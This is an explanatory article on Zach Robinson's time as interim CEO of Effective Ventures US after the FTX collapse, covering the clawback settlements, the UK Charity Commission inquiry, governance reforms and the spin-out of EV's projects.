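# Zach Robinson as interim CEO of Effective Ventures US after the FTX collapse

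## The FTX collapse and Robinson's appointment

Zachary Robinson became interim chief executive of Effective Ventures Foundation USA (EV US) on 30 January 2023, eleven weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. EV US and its British sister charity, EV UK, were together known as Effective Ventures (EV, or EVF in early documents). They were the legal home of about a dozen organisations in the effective altruism movement, to which FTX had been a major donor. Neither charity had employed a chief executive before the collapse. Robinson's job was to handle the crisis on the American side and help EV US move towards a better long-term structure. At the end of 2023, *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (West, Rose and colleagues, 2023) announced that he would next lead the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the community-building organisation inside EV.

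Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its members give to charities they judge unusually cost-effective, like those that hand out anti-malaria nets, or work on dangers they think the world neglects, such as pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Some take highly paid jobs to give the money away, which the movement calls "earning to give".

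### FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said that he was earning to give. As a young trader at Jane Street he donated around half his salary, and in autumn 2017 he worked for about two months as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name that then covered EV's charities as well as the community-building group. He later founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, with a colleague from CEA, and started the FTX exchange in 2019. His FTX Foundation made grants through a programme called the Future Fund, which had committed around $160 million to 110 nonprofits by September 2022.

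Much of the two companies' money belonged to FTX's customers. Alameda had a practically unlimited line of credit on the exchange without having to post collateral. It also held customers' cash directly, because FTX at first had no bank account and used Alameda to receive deposits. In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that most of Alameda's holdings were in FTT, a token that FTX issued. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then said that his firm would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Binance agreed to buy FTX on 8 November but backed out a day later. On 11 November, FTX, Alameda and more than 130 associated companies declared bankruptcy.

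The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and in March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

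As of early December 2026, Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence still stood despite his attempts to overturn them. Kaplan denied his motion for a new trial on 28 April 2026. Bankman-Fried had drafted it himself and then tried to withdraw it, saying the judge would not be fair, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. Neumeister quotes the judges as writing that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their funds were safe. Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he went to the Supreme Court. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he asked whether evidence about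 victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this kind and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine.

None of this was settled when Robinson took the job, four weeks after Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty and eight months before the trial.

### Two charities and a dozen projects

EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young organisations, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It grew into a fiscal sponsor, a charity that gives other groups its legal status, bank accounts and administration, and carries their liabilities. EV called these groups projects. By January 2023 it had eleven named projects, plus some shared offices and three people doing independent work. CEA ran conferences and an online forum. Longview Philanthropy advised large donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI researched AI policy,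 and BlueDot Impact ran courses on AI. EV also had a magazine, *Asterisk*, and a conference venue near Oxford, Wytham Abbey.

These projects looked like separate charities to outsiders and to many people within the movement, since each had its own name, website and director. Legally there were only two charities, mostly for tax reasons. American donors generally get tax relief only for gifts to American charities, and British donors need a British charity to claim Gift Aid, so EV kept a charity in each country and the two supported the projects jointly.

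Until shortly before the collapse, both charities, EV UK and EV US, had also called themselves the Centre for Effective Altruism, so "CEA" could mean either one project or the legal entities that contained all the projects. In *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, Cotton-Barratt and rebecca (2023) compared the renaming to Google becoming Alphabet and admitted that EV's first attempt to explain it had been unclear. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of EV UK, and Rebecca Kagan, a trustee of EV US, wrote the announcement for the two boards.

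Because the projects were all inside two charities, the bankruptcy affected all of them. The people who run a bankrupt company for its creditors can try to recover money that it paid out before it failed, including donations, through a claim called a clawback. If the Future Fund had given an independent project two million dollars and the project had spent it all, it might have had nothing left to recover. For a project inside EV, the claim would have fallen on the charity, which also held money for projects that had never applied to FTX. In the discussion beneath the announcement, Cotton-Barratt made the general point that a project too poor to be worth suing by itself loses that protection once it belongs to something larger. He warned that he was speaking from theory and not about EV's own case.

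EV's management structure was not designed for such a shared risk. A central team handled operations, but every project leader reported directly to a board of part-time trustees. One commenter on the announcement, who wrote as Jason and had no inside knowledge, doubted that any board could properly oversee close to a dozen direct reports whose actions could each affect the whole charity. Robinson later described much the same weakness. He said that in mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started that July and covered the British projects, and that EV US had no full-time equivalent. He added that EV had no policy for what would happen if one project put the others at risk. He said the boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX failed but had mostly not acted on them.

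### The trustees with FTX posts

EV had ties to FTX through people as well as grants. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation while sitting on both EV boards. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund and a trustee of EV UK. The Future Fund's team resigned together when FTX collapsed, but both men kept their seats at EV. From early November 2022, they were recused from discussions and decisions about FTX.

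Recusal addressed the most obvious conflict of interest but left the boards short of people. EV UK's five trustees were MacAskill, Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, and only three of them could now take part in decisions about FTX. EV US had Beckstead, Kagan and Nicole Ross, which left two people to decide how the charity should respond to the largest legal threat it had faced. Because FTX affected the budget, the lawyers' work and nearly every public statement, recused trustees missed much of the boards' business that winter.

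### The appointment

For the first few weeks, the trustees tried to run the response themselves. They set up crisis procedures, answered the press, helped projects work out how losing FTX money would affect their budgets, and prepared for attention from regulators and lawyers. They also began to coordinate the legal, financial and communications strategies of projects that had mostly operated independently. Cotton-Barratt and rebecca conceded that boards make poor executives, and gave this as the reason for hiring chief executives.

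EV UK appointed an interim chief executive first. In mid-November 2022 its board chose Howie Lempel, who took leave from running 80,000 Hours. Lempel had spent two years at Yale Law School, worked on white-collar crime at the Manhattan district attorney's office, and been the first programme officer for global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker and one of the movement's largest funders.

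Robinson also came from Open Philanthropy, where as chief of staff he had managed communications teams, helped to set organisation-wide policies and looked for new causes in global health and wellbeing. Before that he was director of product and strategy at a start-up, Ivy Research Council, and a consultant at Bain and Company. His résumé was a generalist manager's and included no bankruptcy or charity law, and the boards were recruiting in-house lawyers alongside the two chief executives. Unlike Lempel, he had not been running one of the projects whose interests he would now have to weigh against those of the others. Still, both boards had chosen someone from the small world of EA institutions, who understood the projects and could start quickly but was less independent of the network that had been so close to FTX.

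EV announced both appointments in a post on 30 January 2023, the day Robinson started full time. Lempel had by then led EV UK for more than two months. Cotton-Barratt and rebecca called the delay a mistake and apologised for it. They also said more broadly that EV had been wrong not to invest more in transparency, although a footnote adds that opinions differed on how much more it should have done. They described the post as the boards' first major public communication since the collapse. It was finally prompted by the chief executives' need to share urgent news, since they could not easily speak for the charities until their appointments were public. Larks, a reader who had seen a draft, still could not understand why the announcement had taken so long, given that public companies report a new chief executive at once.

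Another reader, Jeff Kaufman, asked why EV needed two chief executives when multinational companies have one. Cotton-Barratt replied that neither charity was part of the other. EV UK had once been a member of EV US, with a formal role in it, but no longer was, and each charity had its own board and its own country's law to follow. That explains why there were two posts, but not why different people had to fill them. Jason offered better reasons, again as an outsider's guess. One charity might face much larger clawback claims than the other, in which case their interests would diverge. The American charity might also want to keep the British regulator out of its affairs, which would be difficult if its chief executive answered to that regulator in his other role. Kaufman objected that multinationals have these problems too. Jason agreed, but said that a parent company usually owns its subsidiaries,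 so a shared chief executive serves the same shareholders throughout, whereas EV US owed its duties to the public and not to EV UK. His first two points at least concerned real pressures, since the FTX estate did pursue its money and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into EV UK alone.

### What the job covered

Robinson had less power than his title suggested. The boards said both interim posts were for handling crises and steering the charities towards a better structure, and set no end date. Max Dalton continued to lead CEA, and the other project leaders stayed in their roles.

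Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and frequent critic of EA institutions, asked under the announcement who was now ultimately responsible. Kagan replied two days later that a project's own leader was responsible if it chose a bad strategy or botched a programme. The interim chief executives were responsible for matters that affected multiple projects, mainly the legal response, coordination and the structure of the organisation. The boards were responsible if they had picked the wrong person for either role or failed to supervise them. Project leaders still reported to the boards on most matters, but a chief executive could set policies for the whole charity that project leaders had to follow.

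Robinson's influence came from that exception. He could not tell 80,000 Hours what careers to recommend, but he could help decide how every American project handled money, contracts and public statements. Sempere wondered whether this would make EV timid. Jason thought some extra caution was unavoidable, since a gamble by one project now visibly endangered the rest. Cotton-Barratt saw a further risk in the new posts, because a chief executive might be blamed for disasters but get no credit when a project did well. He said the boards would also judge Lempel and Robinson on whether project leaders felt able to make ambitious plans, though he granted that this is harder to measure than whether something went wrong.

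*Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, a notice that readers were discussing by 18 April 2023, still described Robinson as interim chief executive when he joined the charity's board. In a later account, he writes that he was hired as interim chief executive, but he gives the post he still held at the time of writing as chief executive of EV US.

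## The repayment to the FTX estate and the British inquiry

EV's largest legal problem when Robinson arrived was the money it had accepted from FTX. The FTX estate, the bankrupt companies under court-supervised management, was trying to recover money for customers and creditors. By the end of 2023, the two EV charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX in 2022.

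### How a clawback works

Under American law, a charity can owe money to a bankrupt donor's creditors even if it took the gift in good faith. Black and Lowenthal (2023), in *A Primer on Avoidance Actions in the Context of Crypto Bankruptcies*, give the example of a man who sells his new car to a friend for $1 the day before he files for bankruptcy. This leaves his creditors with $1 instead of a car, so whoever is running the bankruptcy can sue the friend to undo the sale.

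Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows an estate to undo transfers made in the two years before the filing if it can prove actual or constructive fraud. Actual fraud means that the bankrupt company made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Constructive fraud requires no proof of intent, but the estate must show that the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in financial trouble, for example because it was already insolvent.

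FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so the two-year period went back to November 2020 and covered every payment EV received in 2022. Older gifts could also be recoverable, because another section of the code allows an estate to rely on state law, which Black and Lowenthal warn can extend the period to as much as ten years in some cases. A different rule, for payments that favour one existing creditor over the others, generally goes back only 90 days and is less relevant to donations.

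Gifts are harder to defend than purchases because the statute protects a good-faith recipient only to the extent that it gave "value" in exchange. If FTX had paid a caterer $50,000 for $50,000 worth of lunches, a caterer who acted in good faith could keep the money. A charity that spent the same $50,000 on a conference for students gave FTX nothing comparable, so it could have acted in good faith and still have no value to set against the claim. Hughes and Powers, both lawyers, made the same point about politicians who had taken FTX money in *Campaign vendors are the next clawback targets in FTX bankruptcy*. They thought campaigns had "very little defense", since a contribution is essentially a gift, but that the printers and consultants the campaigns had paid probably did have one.

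Congress wrote an exception for charities that blocks constructive-fraud claims against a charitable contribution if the gift was no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income, or if it was larger but in line with the donor's usual giving. But the statute defines a charitable contribution as one made by "a natural person", so grants from a company do not qualify. The exception also does not block claims of actual fraud.

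A charity also could not avoid a claim by passing the money on. Under section 550, which FindLaw reproduces, an estate can recover from the first recipient of a transfer or from later ones, unless the later recipient gave value in good faith and did not know the transfer could be voided. Several EV projects existed partly to pass on donors' money, so their grantees had reason to worry too.

### The money in Britain

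EV UK told the Charity Commission about its exposure to FTX on 19 November 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy. It held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The trustees set the money apart from the charity's other funds. On 2 December they told the Commission that they had excluded the two trustees with FTX posts from decisions about the bankruptcy.

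They also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency, Britain's agency for serious and organised crime. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people can commit an offence by dealing with property they suspect is criminal in some way. To avoid this, they can report the suspicion to the agency and ask for a defence before they act. The defence is not a ruling that the money is clean, but without it, even sending the money back to the estate might have exposed the trustees to prosecution.

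The Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022 and announced it on 30 January 2023, the day Robinson started. In *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, it said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at that time but saw potential risks to the charity's assets. The inquiry would examine how the trustees were protecting those assets, how they ran the charity, and how they handled relationships with funders, including conflicts of interest.

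Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' and Strategic Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* lists Robinson as company secretary from 11 February to 14 July 2023, during part of the inquiry. A company secretary is an officer who typically looks after a company's records and official filings. The Commission's report does not mention Robinson, and it credits the protective steps to the trustees, who had begun them before EV US hired him.

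### The settlements

EV US's settlement with FTX became public when FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve it. Cameron (2023) reported the request on 14 November 2023 in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted about the filing on the Effective Altruism Forum and guessed that Robinson's former employer, Open Philanthropy, was paying for the settlement.

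According to the court papers, which commenters on his post examined, EV US had received about $25.24 million from FTX sources, about $22.54 million of it in 2022 and the remaining $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. EV US would return all of the 2022 money, and the estate would give up its claim to the rest. Most of the 2022 money had been for CEA and Longview Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million had been for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high-school students, and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can.

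The obvious worry was that end-of-year donations would go to FTX's creditors. Robinson replied that new donations would not pay for the settlement, that EV had already secured the funding, and that no project would have to contribute anything more. He said EV would not use past donations to specific projects either, except those from FTX. He also corrected Habryka on who had filed the motion, which was FTX's side, as is normal in bankruptcy cases. He said EV would not comment further until the settlement process was over.

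A month later, on 13 December, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that both charities had settled and paid a total of $26,786,503, which he described as 100% of what they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. He wrote that all the money paid was either FTX money or money that EV had allocated to the settlement "with the knowledge and support of their original donor". He expected the settlements to end matters with the estate permanently.

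The amounts are well documented, but the account of where the money came from is Robinson's own. He did not name the donor or say how much of the total was unspent FTX money, and neither of his statements confirmed or denied Habryka's guess about Open Philanthropy. EV UK had ring-fenced £3.3 million and $300,000, and its accounts record a repayment of £3,340,021, so it had roughly enough FTX money on hand to cover the repayment. The repayment was only about 5 percent of its income for the year, which Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* gives as £61.95 million.

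### The end of the inquiry

The Charity Commission concluded its inquiry on 22 May 2024. It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after FTX collapsed, taken independent legal advice and cooperated fully. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX Foundation money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. Rob Gledhill, who had become EV UK's chief executive that January, welcomed the findings the same day in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024).

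The Commission was more critical of how EV UK had operated before the collapse. Until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The charity's governing document had rules for managing conflicts, but trustees and staff had no formal training in recognising or reporting them. It was unclear at any given time whether the two trustees tied to FTX were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. EV UK also had financial policies that it did not follow or regularly review as it grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Its income tripled from £18.6 million to £55.7 million in the year to June 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024).

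These criticisms make the finding about conflicts a little less reassuring, because a charity that does not ask its trustees to declare their interests will have few records that could reveal a badly handled conflict. Still, the Commission used its legal powers several times to get information and documents from the trustees and from third parties, rather than simply taking the trustees' word.

The inquiry also came to cover a past safeguarding incident unrelated to FTX, which the trustees reported in February 2023. It involved a former trustee and took place before that person joined the board. The trustees' own investigation found no wider pattern within the charity, but found that EV UK needed clearer complaints procedures. In January 2024, the Commission gave formal advice on strengthening the safeguarding policies.

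All these findings are about EV UK. The Commission did not examine EV US, the charity Robinson ran, which had received more than five times as much FTX money in 2022 and repaid it. The trustee who ran the FTX Foundation had also sat on EV US's board, so the same doubts about divided roles could have arisen there, but the Commission made no finding on that. Nor did it assess whether the British settlement was a good deal; EV UK decided to repay and then informed the regulator.

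The report also contained a figure that puzzled Habryka. According to the Commission, the charity had returned $4,246,503.16, while Robinson had announced nearly $27 million. Habryka wrote that this seemed "directly in conflict" with Robinson's summary, but guessed that the Commission had counted only EV UK. Another commenter confirmed that he was right. The arithmetic works almost to the cent:

| Charity | Repaid to the FTX estate |
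|---|---|
| EV UK | $4,246,503.16 |
| EV US | about $22,540,000 |
| Both, as Robinson announced | $26,786,503 |

EV UK had already told Civil Society in January 2024 that its share was $4.3 million. EV UK had stopped being the sole member of EV US in December 2022, so EV UK (2023) left EV US out of its financial statements.

### Whether full repayment was a good bargain

When the American deal became public, one commenter under Habryka's post suggested that EV US had agreed to pay back 100 percent because it had most likely concluded that it had no viable defence for the 2022 money, and that it had got the estate to drop the older claims in return. The estate may not have given up much by dropping them. The 2019 payments were tiny. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, which the commenter remembered as an important legal threshold, and it would have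 been harder to show that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, was already insolvent in 2018.

The commenter also suggested that EV US might have thought a lawsuit was worth the money but not the bad publicity. It might also have wanted to be released from having to hand over documents, though the commenter thought this very unlikely because the estate could still demand them from EV UK. Robinson did not explain the decision in his announcement. Greg Colbourn asked beneath it whether EV had volunteered the money or paid under pressure, and what this meant for other grantees. The answers came from readers without inside knowledge.

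Jason, one of those readers, was wary of drawing lessons for other grantees. Most had received far less than EV, and the estate's lawyers charged up to $2,000 an hour, so he doubted that it would pursue them as hard and thought it might offer them better terms. The court papers gave this some support, acknowledging that it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller groups EV US had passed money to.

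Some people in the movement thought grantees should help the estate whether or not it was likely to sue. The forum post *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* complained that the community had no clear view on returning the money. Community members kept citing an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, but according to the post, the essay dealt only with people who had already spent the money on services.

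In 2024 the case for repaying in full began to look weaker because the estate expected to have more than enough money to pay its creditors. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, written anonymously, argued that a charity that returned a grant could often become a creditor and get the money back, which would make returning it pointless. The author was not a lawyer and took much of the legal explanation from an AI chatbot. One reader objected that a charity that had given FTX nothing in exchange probably had no claim, since an insolvent company is supposed to pay its creditors, not make donations. The author replied that Alameda had wanted the charities' work done and so had arguably received something of value.

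Even if the author was right, the argument came too late for EV. The author thought a charity that had signed a settlement had probably given up any right to become a creditor. When EV US agreed to pay, it could not have counted on a surplus. FTX had not yet filed a full repayment plan, according to the case summary published with Cameron's report, and was still disputing its tax bill. The court approved a final plan on 7 October 2024. CoinDesk (2024) put the average repayment at 118 percent of what customers and creditors had held in November 2022. Cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply since then, so many customers would still get back less than their coins were now worth.

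Another charity was able to return less. In October 2024, FTX asked the court to approve a settlement with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). The foundation had sold donated FTT tokens for $13.6 million and set aside $5 million for grants to other organisations. According to CryptoSlate, it would return at least $8.57 million and its 34,208.70 remaining tokens. The cash came to about 63 percent of the sale proceeds, close to what was left after the grants. But its donors were two FTX executives, Nishad Singh and Caroline Ellison, who had given as individuals. The foundation could therefore at least try to invoke the exception for charitable gifts, which was not available to a charity funded by FTX's companies.

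## Governance reforms and the break-up of Effective Ventures

While its lawyers dealt with the FTX estate, EV rewrote most of its internal rules, and then decided to close. Information about the reforms comes mainly from a long account that Robinson published in October 2024. He did not claim them all as his own work, since some began before he arrived and he left others to Lempel at EV UK. He also thought EV should have made many of them before the crisis, when legal advice would have cost less and staff could have written policies without a regulator watching.

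### New boards

Cotton-Barratt and rebecca listed seven trustees in January 2023, one of whom sat on both boards. All seven had left by October 2024. The table compares them with the trustees Effective Ventures listed on its website in mid-2026.

| Charity | January 2023 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EV UK | Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Tasha McCauley, Claire Zabel | Lincoln Quirk, Eli Rose, Patrick Gruban |
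| EV US | Nick Beckstead, Rebecca Kagan, Nicole Ross | Zach Robinson, Lincoln Quirk, Miriam Rodgers |

Robinson attributed the departures to recusals that kept trustees out of much of the work, burnout and the wish to do other things, a claim of misconduct, and disagreement with the boards and with EA leaders. He did not say which reasons applied to whom, but most are easy to infer. MacAskill and Beckstead were the recused trustees. Kagan resigned in April 2023 over the boards' strategy. McCauley, Zabel and Ross had all wanted to leave earlier but stayed until EV could replace them. Cotton-Barratt resigned in early 2023 after allegations of sexual misconduct. Robinson said these surfaced in "early 2022", which seems to be a mistake, since Cotton-Barratt was still writing for the boards in late January 2023 and, according to the regulator's report, the trustees disclosed the case that February.

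Robinson was one of the first replacements. He joined the EV US board in April 2023 along with Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy. A reader commenting on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* pointed out that all four members were now current or former Open Philanthropy staff, and called this a "conflict of interest nightmare" for a charity that ought to balance the interests of the whole movement. Another noted that Robinson and Ross were also EV employees, which is unusual on a charity's board and meant even more recusals.

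Later appointments partly addressed this complaint. Quirk, a co-founder of the African mobile-money company Wave, joined EV UK on 23 May 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*. In February 2024 Rob Gledhill, who had just succeeded Lempel, announced that Rose would move to the British board and that Anna Weldon, Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, had joined the American board. He also announced a new British trustee, Johnstuart Winchell, who is not on the Commission's current list. Gruban, co-director of EA Germany, joined EV UK that March. Gledhill wrote in *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board* (2024) that he hoped Gruban would be the last new trustee before the projects left.

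Effective Ventures remained tied to its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). EV describes Rose as a programme officer there, and EV UK still relied on the funder for most of its money in the year to June 2025.

EV also changed how it chose trustees. It had previously favoured people who knew philosophy and the movement, but now gave more weight to management experience. Candidates declared their conflicts of interest, listed anything in their past that might cause controversy, and named a former collaborator as a character reference. EV then contacted other people who had worked with them, read their social media and consulted CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about people in the movement. Project leaders could object to finalists.

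Board seats remained hard to fill. Even after the chief executives started, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, and British law makes it very difficult to pay trustees. Robinson thought boards of three or four were too small, because a resignation or a recusal could leave too few people to decide. He planned a board of five for CEA once it was independent.

### Money and donors

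The financial failure Robinson thought most worth admitting was that some projects had spent money in expectation of grants that the FTX Foundation promised in 2022 but never paid. EV covered the spending from its unrestricted funds, which nobody had agreed to give the projects. EV had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money, although its projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million.

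Under the new rules, projects had to keep enough money to operate for a minimum period without new income. EV also tightened budgeting and set rules for when projects could spend. It hired more experienced finance staff, and EV US changed its auditor to Moss Adams. As of October 2024, EV was still making improvements the auditors had asked for, such as reconciling its accounts more often, and projects still could not get financial advice as quickly as Robinson would have liked.

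Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025 state that EV UK as a whole must hold net current assets covering at least six months of operating costs. It had £11.7 million, enough for about a year. But its free reserves, the money not restricted, set aside or tied up in property, were only £62,563, up from a deficit of £1.3 million a year earlier. EV UK could therefore pay its bills but had almost nothing to spare for a sudden claim like the FTX estate's.

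A reader of Robinson's account asked whether the new controls would have helped if there had been no fraud and FTX's donations had ended simply because cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Another reader replied that controls have limits. He argued that a charity that could permanently lose half its income without serious disruption is probably spending too cautiously or raising money that should go elsewhere.

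EV had a policy for vetting donors before FTX failed, but Robinson did not know how much effort went into it. After the collapse, staff had to check the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 (less than 0.1 percent of EV's funding in 2023). They kept a list of people whose money EV would refuse, and EV became more willing to turn down donors because of doubts about their character, even without evidence of a crime. By October 2024, at least one project had decided not to approach a donor because of the new process, but EV had not yet returned a gift on these grounds.

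Robinson conceded that the checks would probably not have exposed FTX. The screening tool EV used draws mainly on existing legal cases and reports of wrongdoing, so it is likely to miss a fraud that nobody has caught. He thought exposing the fraud would have required at least an expert audit of FTX's finances. Allowing for judgements of character might help more in a similar case, but only if someone at EV had heard something damaging and passed it on.

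### Conflicts of interest and misconduct

Before the collapse, the trustees did not regularly discuss the rules on conflicts of interest and rarely prompted one another to step aside. Under the reforms, new trustees filled in forms about their investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships. The boards asked about conflicts again at every vote and sent annual reminders. Staff had to report personal relationships that affected hiring, grants or management. EV UK's lawyers kept a register of conflicts, and new trustees received training, which the Charity Commission had found missing.

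Robinson came to worry that the trustees were now recusing themselves too often, a fair concern with boards this small. Finding trustees without conflicts of interest was a harder problem. People who know the movement well enough to govern its organisations have usually worked, lived or socialised with others in it, and disclosure forms do not remove those ties.

The allegations against Cotton-Barratt made EV's misconduct rules a priority. EV gave staff more people they could report misconduct to, clarified which cases it would escalate, and added an anonymous form. It did much the same for whistleblowers, who could write directly to the boards. Robinson still thought EV's separate policies for misconduct, grievances and harassment might confuse someone unsure about making a report. EV also stopped giving regular reminders of its policies while it was busy moving the projects out.

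### The two charities and the regulator

The formal separation of EV UK and EV US began with the change of membership in December 2022, the month before Robinson arrived. The charities later signed an affiliation agreement on how their boards would stay independent and how the charities would share resources and communicate. Without one, a regulator could have struggled to tell who governed what. In early 2023, EV UK also adopted a written scheme listing the powers its board had delegated to its executives and project leaders.

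Robinson described the separation as a huge and expensive task that EV should have finished long before FTX failed. It also meant that two boards and two chief executives had to agree in an emergency. He said that he and Lempel rarely disagreed, and that two executives could at least decide faster than seven trustees. Despite the separation, Quirk eventually sat on both boards, as Beckstead had in 2022.

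According to Robinson, EV made none of its reforms in response to recommendations from the Charity Commission. The Commission's formal advice on safeguarding, dated 3 January 2024, does not necessarily contradict him. The changes praised in the Commission's final report were to the finance and legal teams and to policies, and EV had begun these well before that date. But if EV UK changed its safeguarding rules in response to the advice, Robinson's statement is too broad.

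Robinson described EV as acting "proactively". EV did not wait for instructions, but EV UK had a strong incentive to act early. It made most of its changes during the inquiry, knowing that the regulator would judge them. Robinson wrote that the Commission looks more favourably on charities that deal with problems before being told to, and he gave this as one reason for commissioning an outside investigation.

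### The decision to close

In November 2023, EV UK's trustees decided to move every project into a new, independent legal entity and to accept no new projects. Robinson announced the plan for both charities on 13 December, in the same post that announced the FTX settlements, and expected it to take one to two years.

Most of the projects wanted to leave. Robinson's main argument for letting them go was the shared legal risk that FTX had exposed. That risk grew with EV's size, because a charity with so much money and so many activities was an attractive target for lawsuits. He wrote that the Centre for the Governance of AI and Longview Philanthropy had very little to gain from sharing a legal entity.

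The projects also disagreed about how much risk to take. Some relied on publicity and called themselves effective altruist, while others did little public outreach and had no EA branding. Any EV-wide rule was therefore too strict for some and too loose for others. EV had never told projects what level of risk they were signing up for, so the reforms after FTX were an unwelcome surprise to many. Supervision was also limited, even though the trustees worked more hours than most charity trustees.

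These are good arguments against EV as it was, but they don't rule out a better-run fiscal sponsor. Robinson agreed. Some project leaders had told him during the crisis that joining EV had been a good choice, and outside organisations were still asking to join. But he thought starting a new sponsor would be better than repairing EV, which had a damaged reputation and was built around two parallel boards and two chief executives. He offered to advise anyone who wanted to set one up.

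Robinson acknowledged that the break-up would be a particular burden for smaller projects, which would have to handle their own payroll, accounts and legal compliance. He and the trustees did not expect this to reduce the projects' impact much.

### Robinson's two jobs

On 28 December 2023, two weeks after the break-up became public, the boards announced that Robinson would also run CEA. A search committee had considered hundreds of candidates, partly through blinded work tests, and West and colleagues reported that the boards accepted its recommendation unanimously. The EV US board had formal authority over the choice. Robinson was a member of that board but was recused throughout, according to a footnote to the announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

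Robinson started at CEA in February 2024 and stayed on as chief executive of EV US, with less time for the job. Gledhill took over primary responsibility for the central operations team. Robinson admitted that EV US and CEA should ideally have had different leaders because of the workload and the conflict of interest. EV had looked for a successor for a long time without finding anyone who knew enough about both operations and the movement. The job was also hard to fill because it would end when EV closed, it attracted public criticism, and candidates could not see the privileged legal information they needed to understand what they were taking on.

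CEA had to arrange its exit from a charity run by its own chief executive, which created a conflict of interest. Weldon, an EV US trustee, was also about to become CEA's chief operating officer. Robinson answered that the interests of CEA and EV mostly coincided because CEA was still part of EV. He said he disclosed conflicts to the board and would step aside where appropriate, for instance over CEA's exit.

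That is more convincing for everyday business than for the break-up, when CEA and the other projects all needed help from the same central staff. But the order in which the projects left does not suggest that Robinson favoured CEA.

### The projects leave

Giving What We Can left on 31 August 2024. The other dates in the table come from EV UK's accounts. Forethought researches how to prepare for very advanced AI, and Non-Trivial runs an online fellowship for teenagers.

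| Project | Exit completed |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |

Legal independence did not always bring in new people. The boards 80,000 Hours announced included Weldon, who was at CEA by then, and an Open Philanthropy employee. Wytham Abbey, the conference venue, closed instead of becoming independent. EV UK first tried to sell the building for what it had paid, then wrote down its value by £8.6 million and sold it for £6 million in November 2025.

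The Centre for Effective Altruism took the longest to separate from EV. In January 2024 it expected to need 12 to 24 months, because it was EV's largest project and had to set up legal entities, hire staff, and sort out visas and intellectual property. That May, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs EVF UK May 2024* (2024) recorded a $460,000 grant towards the cost of the move, and Open Philanthropy gave EV US another $990,000 for the same purpose.

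CEA then took on another project, EA Funds, which ran four grantmaking funds for global development, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement's infrastructure. EA Funds handled at least ten million dollars or pounds, and at most tens of millions, with only two full-time employees, and made grants across borders under complicated rules. In April 2025 CEA announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the two would leave EV on 1 July as a single organisation. EA Funds would get CEA's lawyers and accountants, and CEA would get a way to raise money for the wider movement.

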